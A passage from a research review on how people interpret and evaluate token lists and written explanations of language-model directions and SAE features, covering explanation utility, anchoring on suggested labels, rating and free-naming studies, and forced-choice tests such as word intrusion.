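A researcher can measure how coherent the words are and how much readers agree about them without examining the model. In an identification task, the answer counted as correct is usually the concept the researcher meant the direction to capture, but the direction may have captured something else.

Prediction comes closest to faithfulness, but people can predict correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose a direction responds to text in French, and its list is "Paris, Lyon, baguette". Readers will think it responds to text about France. If all the test passages about France are in French, and none of the others are, readers will predict its activity perfectly. An English passage about Paris would expose the mistake, because readers would expect the direction to be active and it wouldn't be.

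Readers can also agree on an interpretation that comes from the lens rather than the model. He et al. fitted J-lenses on English and on Chinese text, then applied both to identical activations. In Ministral-3-8B, the top tokens differed for 64 to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Refitting the lens on new text in the same language changed the top tokens for only 1 to 10% of prompts. When a Chinese prompt asked a Qwen model for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. Someone who saw only the English result might conclude that the model was working in English, though the difference between the two results came entirely from the text used to fit each lens.

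For these reasons, Barez and colleagues treat human interpretability as a separate dimension from faithfulness and causal validity. Their tests of causal validity don't involve readers. The researcher removes a component to see whether the behaviour gets worse, keeps only that component to see whether the behaviour remains, and checks for effects on other behaviours.

### Explanation utility

To measure whether an explanation helps people, Barez and colleagues define explanation utility as a difference between two accuracies:

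utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

Suppose participants see two sentences and have to say which one activates a direction more strongly. With the token list, they are right 70% of the time. If the sentences contain no clues to the answer, people without the list will score about 50%, so the list's utility is 0.20. But if one sentence in each pair is odd and people tend to choose it, they might score 65% without the list, and the utility would be only 0.05.

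Subtracting people's accuracy without an explanation from their accuracy with it also avoids relying on their own impressions of whether it helped. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions with and without the model's written explanations of its earlier answers. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a utility of 0.02. Measuring only confidence would have made the explanations seem much more helpful than they were. Fluent explanations like these may be more reassuring than a list of tokens.

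An explanation can also have positive utility for reasons other than its content. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on detecting deception in which some participants saw random words highlighted instead of the words that mattered to a model. An equivalent test for token lists would give some participants the list for a different direction. If the wrong list helps as much as the right one, the benefit probably comes from something like closer attention to the task.

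An explanation can also give away the answer to a test question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) mentions this risk for written explanations supplied during the test. It estimates utility by training other models with and without explanations instead of recruiting people. A token list could easily give away the answer too. If participants are asked whether steering will produce the word "hair", and "hair" is on the list, they can copy the answer. Asking about words or sentences that aren't on the list would be more informative.

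### Seeing the label first

The list "spoon, lion, ticket" looks random until it is given the heading "A day at the zoo". Readers can then suppose that the ticket was for entry and the spoon came with ice cream. "At the circus" would work almost as well. A heading makes the list easier to interpret because readers only have to connect each word to the heading, instead of finding something that connects all the words. This is nearly always possible when the heading is a broad concept. A researcher who chose the concept before computing the direction already has a heading in mind, and is therefore a poor judge of whether the list is clear.

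*DECODE* gives an example of how the order in which people read activating examples and suggested labels can affect their interpretation. One expert couldn't find a concept in a feature's examples and borrowed the suggested label "careful examination of records", but marked it as needing revision after returning to the examples and finding several mismatches. Another expert read the suggestions first, and the paper reports that these anchored their interpretation. Two experts are too few to show how common this is, but studies of annotation have found similar effects. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) cites an earlier finding that annotators agree more when they correct a program's labels than when they start from nothing, and other research in which experts were also prone to anchoring, though less strongly. Readers may therefore agree with each other partly because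 they saw the same suggestion.

People don't accept every suggestion, however. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), two groups of annotators accepted 68 to 73% of suggested labels. The rate hardly changed between rounds, which the paper takes as a sign that they remained critical. The stable rate suggests that they didn't become more trusting over time, but they could still have favoured the suggested label on each item.

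Labels also influence language models used as judges. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges under the simplest procedure followed true labels completely and largely ignored misleading ones. Under another procedure, one model also followed misleading labels almost completely.

The obvious precaution is to hide the concept's name until readers have written their own name for the list, as in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), where annotators saw only the words. If a study needs ratings of how well a name fits, it can also have readers rate the same name with lists from other directions, because a rating of 4 out of 5 is weak evidence of fit if the name gets 3.8 with the wrong lists.

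### Experts and lay readers

Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers and opaque to experts in other fields, or the reverse. Token lists can easily have this problem. An interpretability researcher knows to ignore leading spaces and word fragments, but an expert in another field may not. One insect feature from He and colleagues has Chinese and Vietnamese words for "mosquito" among its top tokens, which help only readers who know those languages.

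In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested what people without a background in machine learning could do with logit lens readouts. PatchLens is a browser tool that shows the top token at each layer and position in a prompt. Users can drag an activation from one prompt into another and see whether the model's answer changes. In one example, the readout at "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Moving that activation into a sentence about the Colosseum changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The user can make a prediction from the tokens and check it immediately, but this example covers only one activation and one pair of prompts.

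Before building the tool, the team held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who used the logit lens in a programming notebook. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One of them gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and noticed that "steward" ranked highly in several earlier layers, but the last layer's top token was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student could read the tokens but wasn't sure how to draw firm conclusions from them about the model's general behaviour.

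In the main study, Lincroft and colleagues assigned 32 lay participants to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built. Everyone then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how such models generate text. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the other group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.78 fewer correct answers in the PatchLens group to 0.34 more, so it is unclear which tool taught people more. The PatchLens group reported less mental effort, and 21 of its members wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one in the other group.

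Both groups rated their understanding about equally, at 3.45 and 3.30 out of 5, even though the PatchLens group answered 57% of the questions correctly and the other group 67%. Once both measures were on the same scale, the PatchLens group's self-ratings were higher than its accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with one topic for the other group. The team treats this comparison as descriptive, but it is another reason not to rely on readers' sense that they have understood.

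The study provides little evidence about whether token lists explain directions. Participants saw readouts of activations alongside the prompt, and nobody had to name a fixed direction or match it to a concept. The study also had no expert comparison group. Experts would no doubt find the display easier to read, but they might not be more careful about what they infer from it. Lincroft and colleagues cite earlier research in which machine-learning practitioners trusted the output of interpretability tools too much and applied it beyond what the methods could support.

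## What people see in a word list: ratings and free naming

Several research teams have studied how people interpret word lists. Some asked people to rate lists, for example from 1 (meaningless) to 5 (clear). Others used free naming, in which people write down what the words have in common. Only some of the lists came from a language model, and in some studies people also saw other material.

### What the two tasks measure

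*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) gives this list for a vector in GPT-2: "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". Most people would probably call it coherent, but one might think of drinks and another of restaurants. Both could give it a 5 without anyone noticing that they disagree.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. One person may give a list a 3 where another gives it a 4, so comparing two lists is fair only if the same people rated both or the researchers assigned raters at random. The other lists in the study matter too, since a mediocre list may look good after ten lists of word fragments.

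Free naming shows what link people see between the tokens, but the answers are harder to score than ratings. Suppose three people call the GPT-2 list "beverages", "things on a menu" and "eating out". Agreement is perfect if the researcher counts these as the same answer, but zero if the names must use the same word. It is best to choose the scoring rule before reading the names.

Naming also tests the reader's knowledge. Someone who has never heard of a bassoon or a cor anglais can't name what a list of woodwind instruments has in common, however good the list is. People may also look for a topic and overlook a grammatical pattern, such as every word being a plural noun. Most people will write something if a form has a box for a name, so the form also needs a way to answer that the words have nothing in common.

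Researchers can also show people a list with a name someone else wrote and ask them to rate how well the name fits. Rating is easier than naming, but people may accept several names for the same list, so a high rating means little without ratings of wrong names for comparison.

### Reading GPT-2's own tokens

Geva and colleagues tested almost exactly the kind of list that this question is about. A feed-forward block contains a large set of fixed vectors, which they call value vectors. The version of GPT-2 they used has 3,072 of them in each of its 12 layers. The block's output is a weighted sum of these vectors:

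output = Σ mᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is a value vector, and mᵢ is a number that the block computes from the current activation. Only the m's depend on the text, so each value vector is a fixed direction. The team used the logit lens without normalisation to get a token list for each vector.

They also show what the order of the list means. If s is a token's score for v, adding mv to an activation multiplies the token's probability by e to the power ms, and softmax then rescales every token by the same factor. When m is positive, the tokens at the top are therefore the ones whose probabilities grow by the largest factor. (This assumes that the activation goes straight to the unembedding matrix. Later layers can change the result.)

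The annotators were graduate students in natural language processing. For each vector, they saw only the top 30 tokens, without example texts, and looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens. They described each pattern and classified it as semantic, such as mammals, or syntactic, such as past-tense verbs. They annotated 120 vectors from GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. WikiLM's vocabulary consists of 267,744 whole words, many of them names, so the team added a third category for names.

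Annotators found that 37% of the tokens in GPT-2 fitted a pattern, or about 11 of the 30 on a typical list. In WikiLM it was 55.1%, or between 16 and 17. The team also made lists from ten random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones, and the annotators found patterns covering 16% of those tokens in GPT-2 and 22.7% in WikiLM. The random vectors therefore gave about two-fifths as many patterned tokens as the real ones.

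A careful reader has a good chance of finding a pattern even in a random list, because there are 27,405 ways to choose four tokens from a list of 30 and only one set has to share something. In WikiLM, none of the patterns in the random lists were semantic or syntactic, which leaves only names, and any 30 words from a vocabulary full of names will probably include several. In GPT-2, semantic patterns covered 4% of the tokens in the random lists and 24.9% in the real ones. This sixfold difference is better evidence that the real lists have themes than the overall percentages are.

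The result also depends on what counts as a pattern. The team applied the same procedure to the complete outputs of feed-forward blocks, before splitting them into value vectors. In GPT-2, 46% of the tokens on these lists fitted a pattern, more than for the value vectors. But most of those tokens were in a category for punctuation and very common words such as "the". Without that category, the figure fell to 11.8%, while the figure for value vectors hardly changed. Asking only whether the tokens had something in common would therefore have ranked the two kinds of list in the wrong order.

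Geva and colleagues believe that they underestimated how many vectors represent concepts. Annotators spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each vector and had to interpret rare words, word fragments and words with several meanings. Some patterns also required unusual knowledge, such as "villages in Europe near rivers". The annotators probably did miss patterns like these. But the random vectors show that they also found patterns that had nothing to do with the model, and we can't tell from the percentages which error was larger for the real vectors.

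The annotators saw only tokens, so any pattern they found must have come from the list and their own knowledge. But finding a pattern in four of 30 tokens is a low standard for an explanation. The average GPT-2 list had 1.1 patterns, and nearly two-thirds of its tokens belonged to no pattern. The annotators were also graduate students who work with language models, and lay readers might have done worse.

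Some evidence links the patterns to the model's behaviour. The team reduced toxic language in GPT-2's output by almost half by increasing the weights of ten value vectors, chosen for the words they promote. Because the team changed all ten together, the result doesn't show how often the annotators' description of a single vector would have predicted its effect.

### The Steerling-8B study

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs, the developer of the language model Steerling-8B, studied naming more carefully. It had several people judge each list and included wrong names for comparison. But the words in the lists came from a collection of texts, not from the model.

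Steerling-8B learns a separate direction for each of thousands of named concepts. To train it this way, Guide Labs needed a library of concepts and a large amount of text labelled with them. A language model first tagged short passages with the concepts it found, producing nearly 14 million different tags. The team grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, removed about 17,000 clusters that a language model scored as incoherent, and had a language model name the rest. After merging near-duplicates, they had a library of more than 33,000 concepts, called Atlas.

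The obvious danger is that a language model can give a fluent name to a cluster that makes no sense to people. To test this, the team made a list of what they call lifted words for each concept they sampled. They took the passages labelled with the concept, reduced each word to its dictionary form, and ranked the words by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

P(w | c) is how often word w appears in passages labelled with concept c, and P(w) is how often it appears overall. Suppose "beak" makes up one word in 200 in passages about birds but only one in 10,000 overall. Its lift, P(w | c) / P(w), is 0.005 / 0.0001 = 50. "The" is far more common than "beak" in both, but its lift is close to 1, so it isn't listed. A misspelling that appears only once, in a passage about birds, would get a higher lift than "beak" because it appears nowhere else. The team therefore excluded words that were too rare.

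The study sampled 100 concepts, ten from each of the nine largest branches of a subject classification and ten from the remaining branches combined. In the first phase, nine annotators saw only the lifted words, without the concept's name, description or source text. For each list, they wrote a name and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. The study collected 303 names, with a median of three annotators per concept.

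The mean coherence rating was 3.52. The team counts a 4 or 5 as recognising a concept, and 55% of responses were in that range. Another 27% were a borderline 3, and 17% were a 1 or 2, meaning the annotator found the words noisy or incoherent. So in a large minority of responses, people weren't sure they saw a concept or saw none, even though the team had already removed the least coherent clusters.

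### How far the annotators agreed

To measure agreement on the coherence ratings, the team used an intraclass correlation, ICC(1):

ICC(1) = variance between lists / (variance between lists + variance within lists)

Ratings vary between lists because people find some lists more coherent than others, and within a list because people disagree about it. ICC(1) would be 1 if everyone who rated a list gave it the same rating, and about 0 if ratings of the same list were no more alike than ratings of different lists. The result was 0.43, so differences between lists accounted for a little less than half of the variation in single ratings. The rest includes random error, real differences of opinion and some annotators' general strictness or generosity.

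This is too low to rely on one person's rating of one list. Averages are more reliable because some of the disagreement cancels out. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average of k ratings,

k × 0.43 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.43)

three ratings give about 0.69 and eight give about 0.86.

The study also reports that for 53% of the concepts, the annotators all agreed on whether the words were coherent. If three people each had a 55% chance of calling any list coherent, regardless of which list it was, they would be unanimous only about 26% of the time. The annotators were clearly responding to something in the lists. (The reported standard deviation within concepts, 0.65, would imply an ICC of about 0.6 when set against the total of 1.05. Averaging the standard deviations of very small groups makes the disagreement look smaller than it is, which may explain the gap.)

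These figures all concern coherence ratings. The study doesn't report how often people gave the same list the same name, although it had about three names for each list. If three people all rated a list 5 but named it "contract law", "business deals" and "property sales", their ratings would still count as perfect agreement in the ICC.

### Rating the names

The second phase tested whether people accepted the names. For 34 of the concepts, eight annotators rated from 1 to 5 how well each name fitted the concept's lifted words. The names were the Atlas label, two names that annotators had written in the first phase, and two distractors. The embedding distractor was the label of a different concept with a similar meaning, according to a program that turns phrases into vectors. The taxonomy distractor was the label of a nearby concept in the subject classification. If there was no second human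 name, the team used a deliberately generic filler.

The names appeared in random order, without their origin, and nobody rated a name they had written. The 205 sets of five names gave 1,025 ratings:

| Type of name | Ratings | Mean fit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas label, written by a language model | 205 | 3.98 | 1.04 |
| Name written by an annotator | 402 | 3.50 | 1.17 |
| Embedding distractor | 205 | 2.72 | 1.30 |
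| Taxonomy distractor | 205 | 2.08 | 1.11 |
| Generic filler | 8 | 1.62 | 1.06 |

The gap between the Atlas labels and the distractors is the most important result. The annotators evidently used the words to judge the names and didn't accept every name that sounded plausible. But the embedding distractors were rated fairly high for names that belonged to other concepts. Their ratings had a mean of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 1.30, so some must have been 4 or 5. People can therefore identify the right general area from a lifted-word list without being able to tell exactly which concept it is.

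The Atlas labels also did better than the human names. They received a 4 or 5 in 79% of ratings, compared with 63% for the human names, and in paired comparisons an Atlas label outscored a human name with a probability of 0.62. A model that allows for differences between raters, concepts and labels put the advantage at 0.47 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.65. (The ratings are not independent of each other, which affects how much such intervals can tell us.)

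The people and the language model had different information, so the comparison doesn't show that language models are better at naming word lists. The people saw only the lifted words. The language model wrote its labels from samples of the tags in each cluster, and the lifted words came from passages that the team had labelled with the resulting concepts. An Atlas label is therefore close to being the official answer, which the people had to guess. Some of the concepts were also technical, and according to the paper, not every annotator had the necessary expertise.

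Style could also explain some of the half-point difference between the Atlas labels and the human names. The raters didn't know who had written each name, but a language model's labels may be more polished or more uniform than names that people typed into a form. Style alone isn't enough for a high score, since the distractors were also Atlas labels and scored well below the human names. Having an editor rewrite all the names in one style would have tested whether style affected the ratings.

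Guide Labs also found that names tended to get higher fit ratings when their lists were more coherent. The correlation between a list's coherence in the first phase and the fit of its names in the second was 0.42 for human names and 0.46 for Atlas labels. The Atlas labels' advantage was also smaller for incoherent lists (0.22 points) than for the others (just over 0.5). Both results would be expected if raters were comparing the names with the words, because even the Atlas label doesn't fit well when the words make no sense.

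### From lifted words to the model's own tokens

Guide Labs treats the study as support for the broader claim that people can recognise concepts in "word/token evidence". It uses that claim to justify an automatic score in which a language model judges the tokens that Steerling-8B's own directions promote, although the study's annotators never saw those tokens.

The two kinds of list make similar comparisons. Lift compares a word's frequency in passages about the concept with its usual frequency. By Geva and colleagues' formula, a readout ranks tokens by the ratio of their probability with the direction to their probability without it, at least if no later layers intervene. But lift depends on which words appear in text about the concept, while a readout depends on what the model has learned. If a direction failed to capture its concept, the lifted words would be the same, and only the readout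 could reveal the problem.

Lifted words are also easier to read. Unlike raw tokens, they are whole words in their dictionary form, so "hair" and "hairs" take up one place, and a minimum frequency removes oddities. This may help people find patterns, since annotators found them in more of the tokens from WikiLM, which has a whole-word vocabulary, than from GPT-2. But the two models differ in many other ways, and names account for some of the difference in results.

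Lifted words are probably a better substitute in Steerling-8B than in any other model. Guide Labs trained its concept directions on passages labelled with the same concepts and placed the directions just before the unembedding matrix, so each one contributes directly to every token's score. The words a direction promotes should therefore resemble the words common in its labelled passages. In an ordinary model, a direction from a middle layer isn't tied to labelled passages in this way, and several later layers can change its effect before it reaches the output.

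This would be fairly easy to test. The team could make token lists from the directions for the same 100 concepts, mix them with the lifted-word lists, and have new annotators name and rate both without knowing which was which. If the ratings were similar and the Atlas labels fitted both kinds of list equally well, the results for lifted words would apply to Steerling-8B's tokens. Until someone does this, the study shows that people can often name a good list of words about a concept, but it is unknown how often the model produces such a list.

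### Ranking topics with the document in view

Topic models are programs that find recurring themes in a collection of documents. They traditionally describe each theme with a list of words, so researchers have spent years asking people what they see in such lists. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) builds topic models from SAE features instead of words. Each topic is a group of features, and the reader sees a short written description of each feature.

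The participants were 68 adults with at least a bachelor's-level education in English. Each received ten documents (Wikipedia articles or poems). For each document, they ranked the topics that five models, chosen at random from eight, had assigned to it, according to how well the topics captured its meaning. Three of the eight models were based on SAE features and five on words. In some tasks participants saw the words or descriptions themselves, and in others they saw a language model's one-sentence summary of them.

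The team split each ranking into pairs and converted the results into Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. If two models have scores E₁ and E₂, participants should prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Three of the word-based models, called LDA, ETM and BERTopic, have a direct counterpart that uses SAE features. The table gives the counterpart's score minus the original's:

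| Model | Wikipedia, lists | Wikipedia, summaries | Poems, lists | Poems, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 128 | 0 | 94 | 4 |
| ETM | 104 | 93 | 156 | 160 |
| BERTopic | 164 | 75 | 32 | −42 |

When participants compared word lists with lists of descriptions, they preferred the descriptions in all six cases. The average difference was 113 points, which is equivalent to choosing the descriptions about 66% of the time. When both were summarized, the average fell to 48 points, or about 57%. For LDA, the advantage almost disappeared. Much of the preference for SAE topics therefore seems to come from describing them in phrases instead of single words. The comparison is rough, because a language model wrote the summaries and may have added or removed information.

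One of the paper's examples shows what a word list can miss. It is a poem about a live oak in Louisiana that grows happily alone, which the speaker knows he could never do. LDA-style word lists for the poem include "tree, plants, leaves" and "spring, summer, autumn, winter", from which a reader could hardly tell that it is about loneliness. The SAE descriptions include "emotional connections and feelings of companionship", alongside less relevant ones about agriculture and humour.

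But this study tells us little about whether token lists explain directions. The word lists came from the documents' vocabulary, and the descriptions were automatically generated labels for SAE features, so participants saw no tokens from a readout. The participants also judged which topics suited a document they could read, which someone can do without being able to name the topic from the words alone. Zheng and colleagues designed the task to compare topic models, so it made sense to show the document.

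### Rating SAE features from example texts

Most human ratings of SAE features have the same limitation. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) examined whether people could interpret features from a new type of SAE, the Gated SAE, as easily as those from the standard type. The Gated SAE uses separate calculations to determine which features are active and how strongly.

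Five raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from another, Gemma-7B. The paper describes the raters as experts. They saw the features in random order without knowing which type of SAE each came from. For each feature, they decided whether there was an explanation for its behaviour, especially in the texts that activated it most strongly. They wrote down any explanation they had and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the feature was interpretable.

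With these answers counted as 2, 1 and 0, the Gated SAE's features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The test of whether they were more interpretable gave p = 0.060. The team concluded that the two types were at least comparable but couldn't say for certain that the Gated SAE was better.

Asking for a written explanation makes it harder to answer "Yes" from a vague impression. But each feature had only one rater, so the study can't show whether a second person would have given the same answer or explanation. Using one rater per feature makes sense for comparing two types of SAE, because it covers as many features as possible, but it is much less useful for finding out whether people agree on what a particular feature means.

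We also can't determine from the ratings whether a token list would have been enough. If a feature is active in ten passages about hair, a rater will call it interpretable even if the unembedding matrix gives a list of fragments. Other human ratings of SAE features from 2024 also relied on activating texts, sometimes shown next to a list of the tokens whose probabilities the feature affected most. A rater who sees both can base the explanation entirely on the texts.

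To find out what the token list contributes, researchers would need to divide the raters into three groups that see only the list, only the texts, or both. If raters who saw both did no better than those who saw only the texts, the list would have added nothing. If raters who saw only the list wrote confident names that didn't match the other groups' names, this would suggest that the list reflects something different from what activates the feature, as with the "hair" feature in Gemma-2, whose list reflected its effect on the output.

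## Forced-choice tests of token lists

Guide Labs' word lists got a mean coherence rating of 3.52 out of 5, which is hard to interpret because nobody knows what rating people would have given a worthless list. A forced-choice task has a known baseline. The participant must pick one of m options, and the researcher knows beforehand which one is correct. Someone who learns nothing from the list should be right about once in every m questions. If people choose correctly 70% of the time from four options, they have probably learned something from the list, since guessing would give 25%.

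Forced choice also makes strict and generous participants easier to compare, because someone who would rate every list 5 still has to pick one option. But a correct answer doesn't show whether the participant was certain or torn between two options.

The researcher decides which answer is correct when people look for an intruding word or match a list to a concept. The answer comes from running the model only when people predict which text activates the direction.

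### Finding the intruding word

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, devised a task called word intrusion to test topic models. Participants saw six words in random order and picked the one that didn't belong. One of their examples is

dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow

Most people quickly pick "apple". In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" nothing connects the words, so people tend to choose at random.

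To make an item, the team chose a topic at random and took its five most probable words. They drew the intruder at random from words that had a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another. The first condition made the intruder unlikely to fit the topic, and the second kept people from rejecting it just because it was rare.

The team fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each time. They removed proper nouns, because participants in early trials had needed too much encyclopedic knowledge. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, answered each item. The score for a topic, which the team called model precision, is

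model precision = participants who picked the intruder / all participants

Guessing would give an average score of 1/6, or about 17%. LDA, one of the standard topic models, scored highest in most cases. The correlated topic model (CTM) scored lowest, although it was generally the best at predicting the words in unseen documents. Better predictions tended to go with less coherent lists, which was surprising because researchers had often judged topic models by how well they made such predictions.

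Wrong answers can also be informative when workers agree on them. One topic's five words were "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" instead of the intruder. The topic's precision was at most 1/8, which is below chance, but the workers clearly weren't guessing. They saw a political theme with one stray word. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) compares how often annotators agreed on the correct intruder with how often they agreed on a wrong word.

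Precision also tended to be lower for words with more dictionary senses. The correlation was weak (−0.235), but token lists also contain ambiguous words such as "bug".

Other researchers later used word intrusion on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. They ranked the vocabulary by one coordinate and showed people the top words. This amounts to scoring every word's vector against a direction along that coordinate, so these lists are closer to a token-level readout than topic lists are. However, an embedding has no later layers that could change the direction's effect. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), three annotators judged sets of five words such as "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", where "identity" is the intruder. Each intruder ranked in the bottom half on the coordinate being tested and in the top 10% on another coordinate.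 *SPINE* (2017) used the same rule to choose intruders.

In 2024, *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* called word intrusion the de facto test of interpretability. Its version let annotators mark all the words as consistent. This option is sensible, but it makes the chance level depend on how often annotators choose it.

*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) objects that word intrusion is expensive and gives only a yes-or-no result for each dimension. The second objection applies to one participant's answer, but a dimension's score across eight participants can take nine values.

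The same task works with texts. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people looked for the text that didn't belong among examples that activated an SAE feature. They averaged 65% accuracy across 56 features, where chance was 20%. Accuracy was lower, but still above chance, for examples that activated the feature more weakly. This result shows how much people can work out from activating texts alone, without a token list.

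An item for a token list could use the GPT-2 vector that Geva and colleagues described, with an intruder from another vector's list:

tea, burgers, lawsuit, soda, sushi, coffee

Almost everyone would pick "lawsuit", whether they were thinking of drinks or of restaurants, so word intrusion measures coherence and not agreement.

### Matching a list to a concept

Suppose a researcher computes a direction from texts about beekeeping and gets the list "honey, wax, queen, smoke, swarm, frames". The item might be:

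Which concept does this list describe?

- beekeeping
- candle-making
- monarchy
- forest fires

Each wrong option fits at least one word, so people have to consider several words to be sure of the answer. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

No published study seems to have asked people to match a readout's tokens to concepts in this way. However, in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) had a language model identify steering vectors' concepts from ten candidates.

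The closest human test is probably topic intrusion, a second task from Chang and colleagues. Participants read a document's title and first few sentences, then picked which of four eight-word lists didn't belong. Three lists showed the document's most probable topics, and the fourth showed a random topic with a low probability.

The score takes into account how bad a mistake was:

topic log odds = average of (log θ_intruder − log θ_chosen)

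Here θ is the topic model's estimate of a topic's share of the document. The score is 0 if everyone finds the intruder. If the intruder's share is 0.001, wrongly rejecting a topic with a share of 0.01 scores −2.3, and rejecting one with a share of 0.3 scores −5.7. A matching task could likewise penalize "candle-making" less than "monarchy", if the researcher fixed the penalties before collecting answers.

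Scores were high for Wikipedia articles on narrow subjects, such as the Lindy Hop, a dance, and low for the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce. But participants could compare the lists with a document, so they didn't have to recognise a concept from the words alone, and neither did participants in Zheng and colleagues' ranking study.

### Choosing between two texts

The invented list "Paris, Lyon, baguette", for a direction that responds to text in French, makes a good item for testing prediction:

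Which text activates the direction more strongly?

- The last train to Paris leaves at nine.
- Il neige ce matin à Montréal.

The second text is correct, but most readers would choose the first.

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a human test with this design. They had trained a language model to explain SAE features and compared its explanations with those from four other sources. Three annotators judged 50 features each. For each question, they read an explanation and two texts, one that strongly activated the feature and one with a similar meaning that did not activate it. The team hid the source of each explanation and randomised the order of the features, questions and texts.

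| Source of the explanation | Mean correct out of 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 87% |
| Claude | 40.67 | 81% |
| GPT | 37.33 | 75% |
| Activation Oracles, a model trained to answer questions about activations | 31.67 | 63% |
| Neuronpedia, a public library of SAE features | 31.00 | 62% |

The annotators read written explanations, not token lists, and a written explanation can include conditions that a list can't. SAEExplainer described one feature as responding to film titles containing the word "Hates". In the paper's automatic tests, a text about a man writing down such titles had an activation of 12.44. GPT-5 had explained the same feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a text full of such verbs had an activation of zero. A token list headed by "hates" would probably lead people to the right text, but it wouldn't show whether the word also activates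 the feature outside film titles.

The task is fairly demanding because the two texts are similar, so recognising the general subject isn't enough. But the study didn't test annotators without an explanation, so we don't know whether they would have scored 50% from the texts alone. The paper also doesn't say whether any annotator saw the same two texts with more than one explanation. If so, a clear explanation could have revealed the answer to a later question that used a vague one.

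Researchers can test predictions about steering in the same way, by showing one text the model wrote with the direction added and one it wrote without it. This is a fairer test for directions in late layers, whose lists tend to describe what they promote instead of what activates them. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, had a language model compare steered and unsteered outputs in random order, and counted a "tie" as wrong. This lowers the chance level from 50% to 40% for a judge that can't tell the outputs apart, answers "tie" a fifth of the time and otherwise guesses. A study with people should either forbid ties or count each one as half a correct answer.

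### When people without an explanation beat chance

People can sometimes do better than chance without understanding the explanation at all. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* for a task from earlier research on image-recognition models. Participants saw images that strongly activated part of a model and others that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly.

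In a control experiment, the team replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carried little or no information about the feature. Accuracy should then have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for the model ResNet-50 (62 participants, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the model ViT-B/32 (46 participants, 1,840 trials). Participants could still see the weakly activating images and use them to work by elimination. If those images all showed corn, for example, the new image with corn was probably the wrong choice.

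In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Subtracting the control results reverses their order, leaving ViT-B/32 with about 26 points and ResNet-50 with about 23. A test of token lists could have the same problem if people see the lowest-scoring tokens as well as the highest. This is another reason to measure explanation utility, which uses people's accuracy without the list as the baseline.

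For their main study, Colin and colleagues dropped forced choice. Participants looked at images that activated a feature, then either clicked where they expected to find it in a new image or described it in their own words. The team recruited about 440 people and analysed the 377 who passed at least four of six practice trials, correctly answered all four catch trials (questions that anyone paying attention should get right) and finished within three standard deviations of the average time. The team set these rules in advance.

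A study of token lists could copy this procedure, with the "apple" item as a catch trial. But catch trials should use very common words, because trials that depend on vocabulary will exclude people who find token lists difficult and so make the lists look clearer than they are.

The team also put the clicks on a common scale. Let p be the proportion of an image's pixels with a lower activation than the clicked one, and let p_μ be the proportion below the image's mean activation. The score is

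s = 0.5 × p / p_μ, if p is less than p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

A click on a pixel with exactly the mean activation scores 0.5, which the team treats as chance. A click at the 80th percentile scores 0.8 if the activation is spread out and p_μ, the percentile of the mean activation, is 0.5. If the activation is concentrated in a small area and p_μ is 0.9, the same click scores only 0.44 because it has missed that area.

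However, random clicking wouldn't necessarily average 0.5. Half of the scale lies on each side of p_μ, so the expected score of a random click is 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, which is 0.5 when p_μ is 0.5 but 0.3 when p_μ is 0.9. The scale makes features easier to compare, but the test still needs a control group that has to guess.

### How distractors set the difficulty

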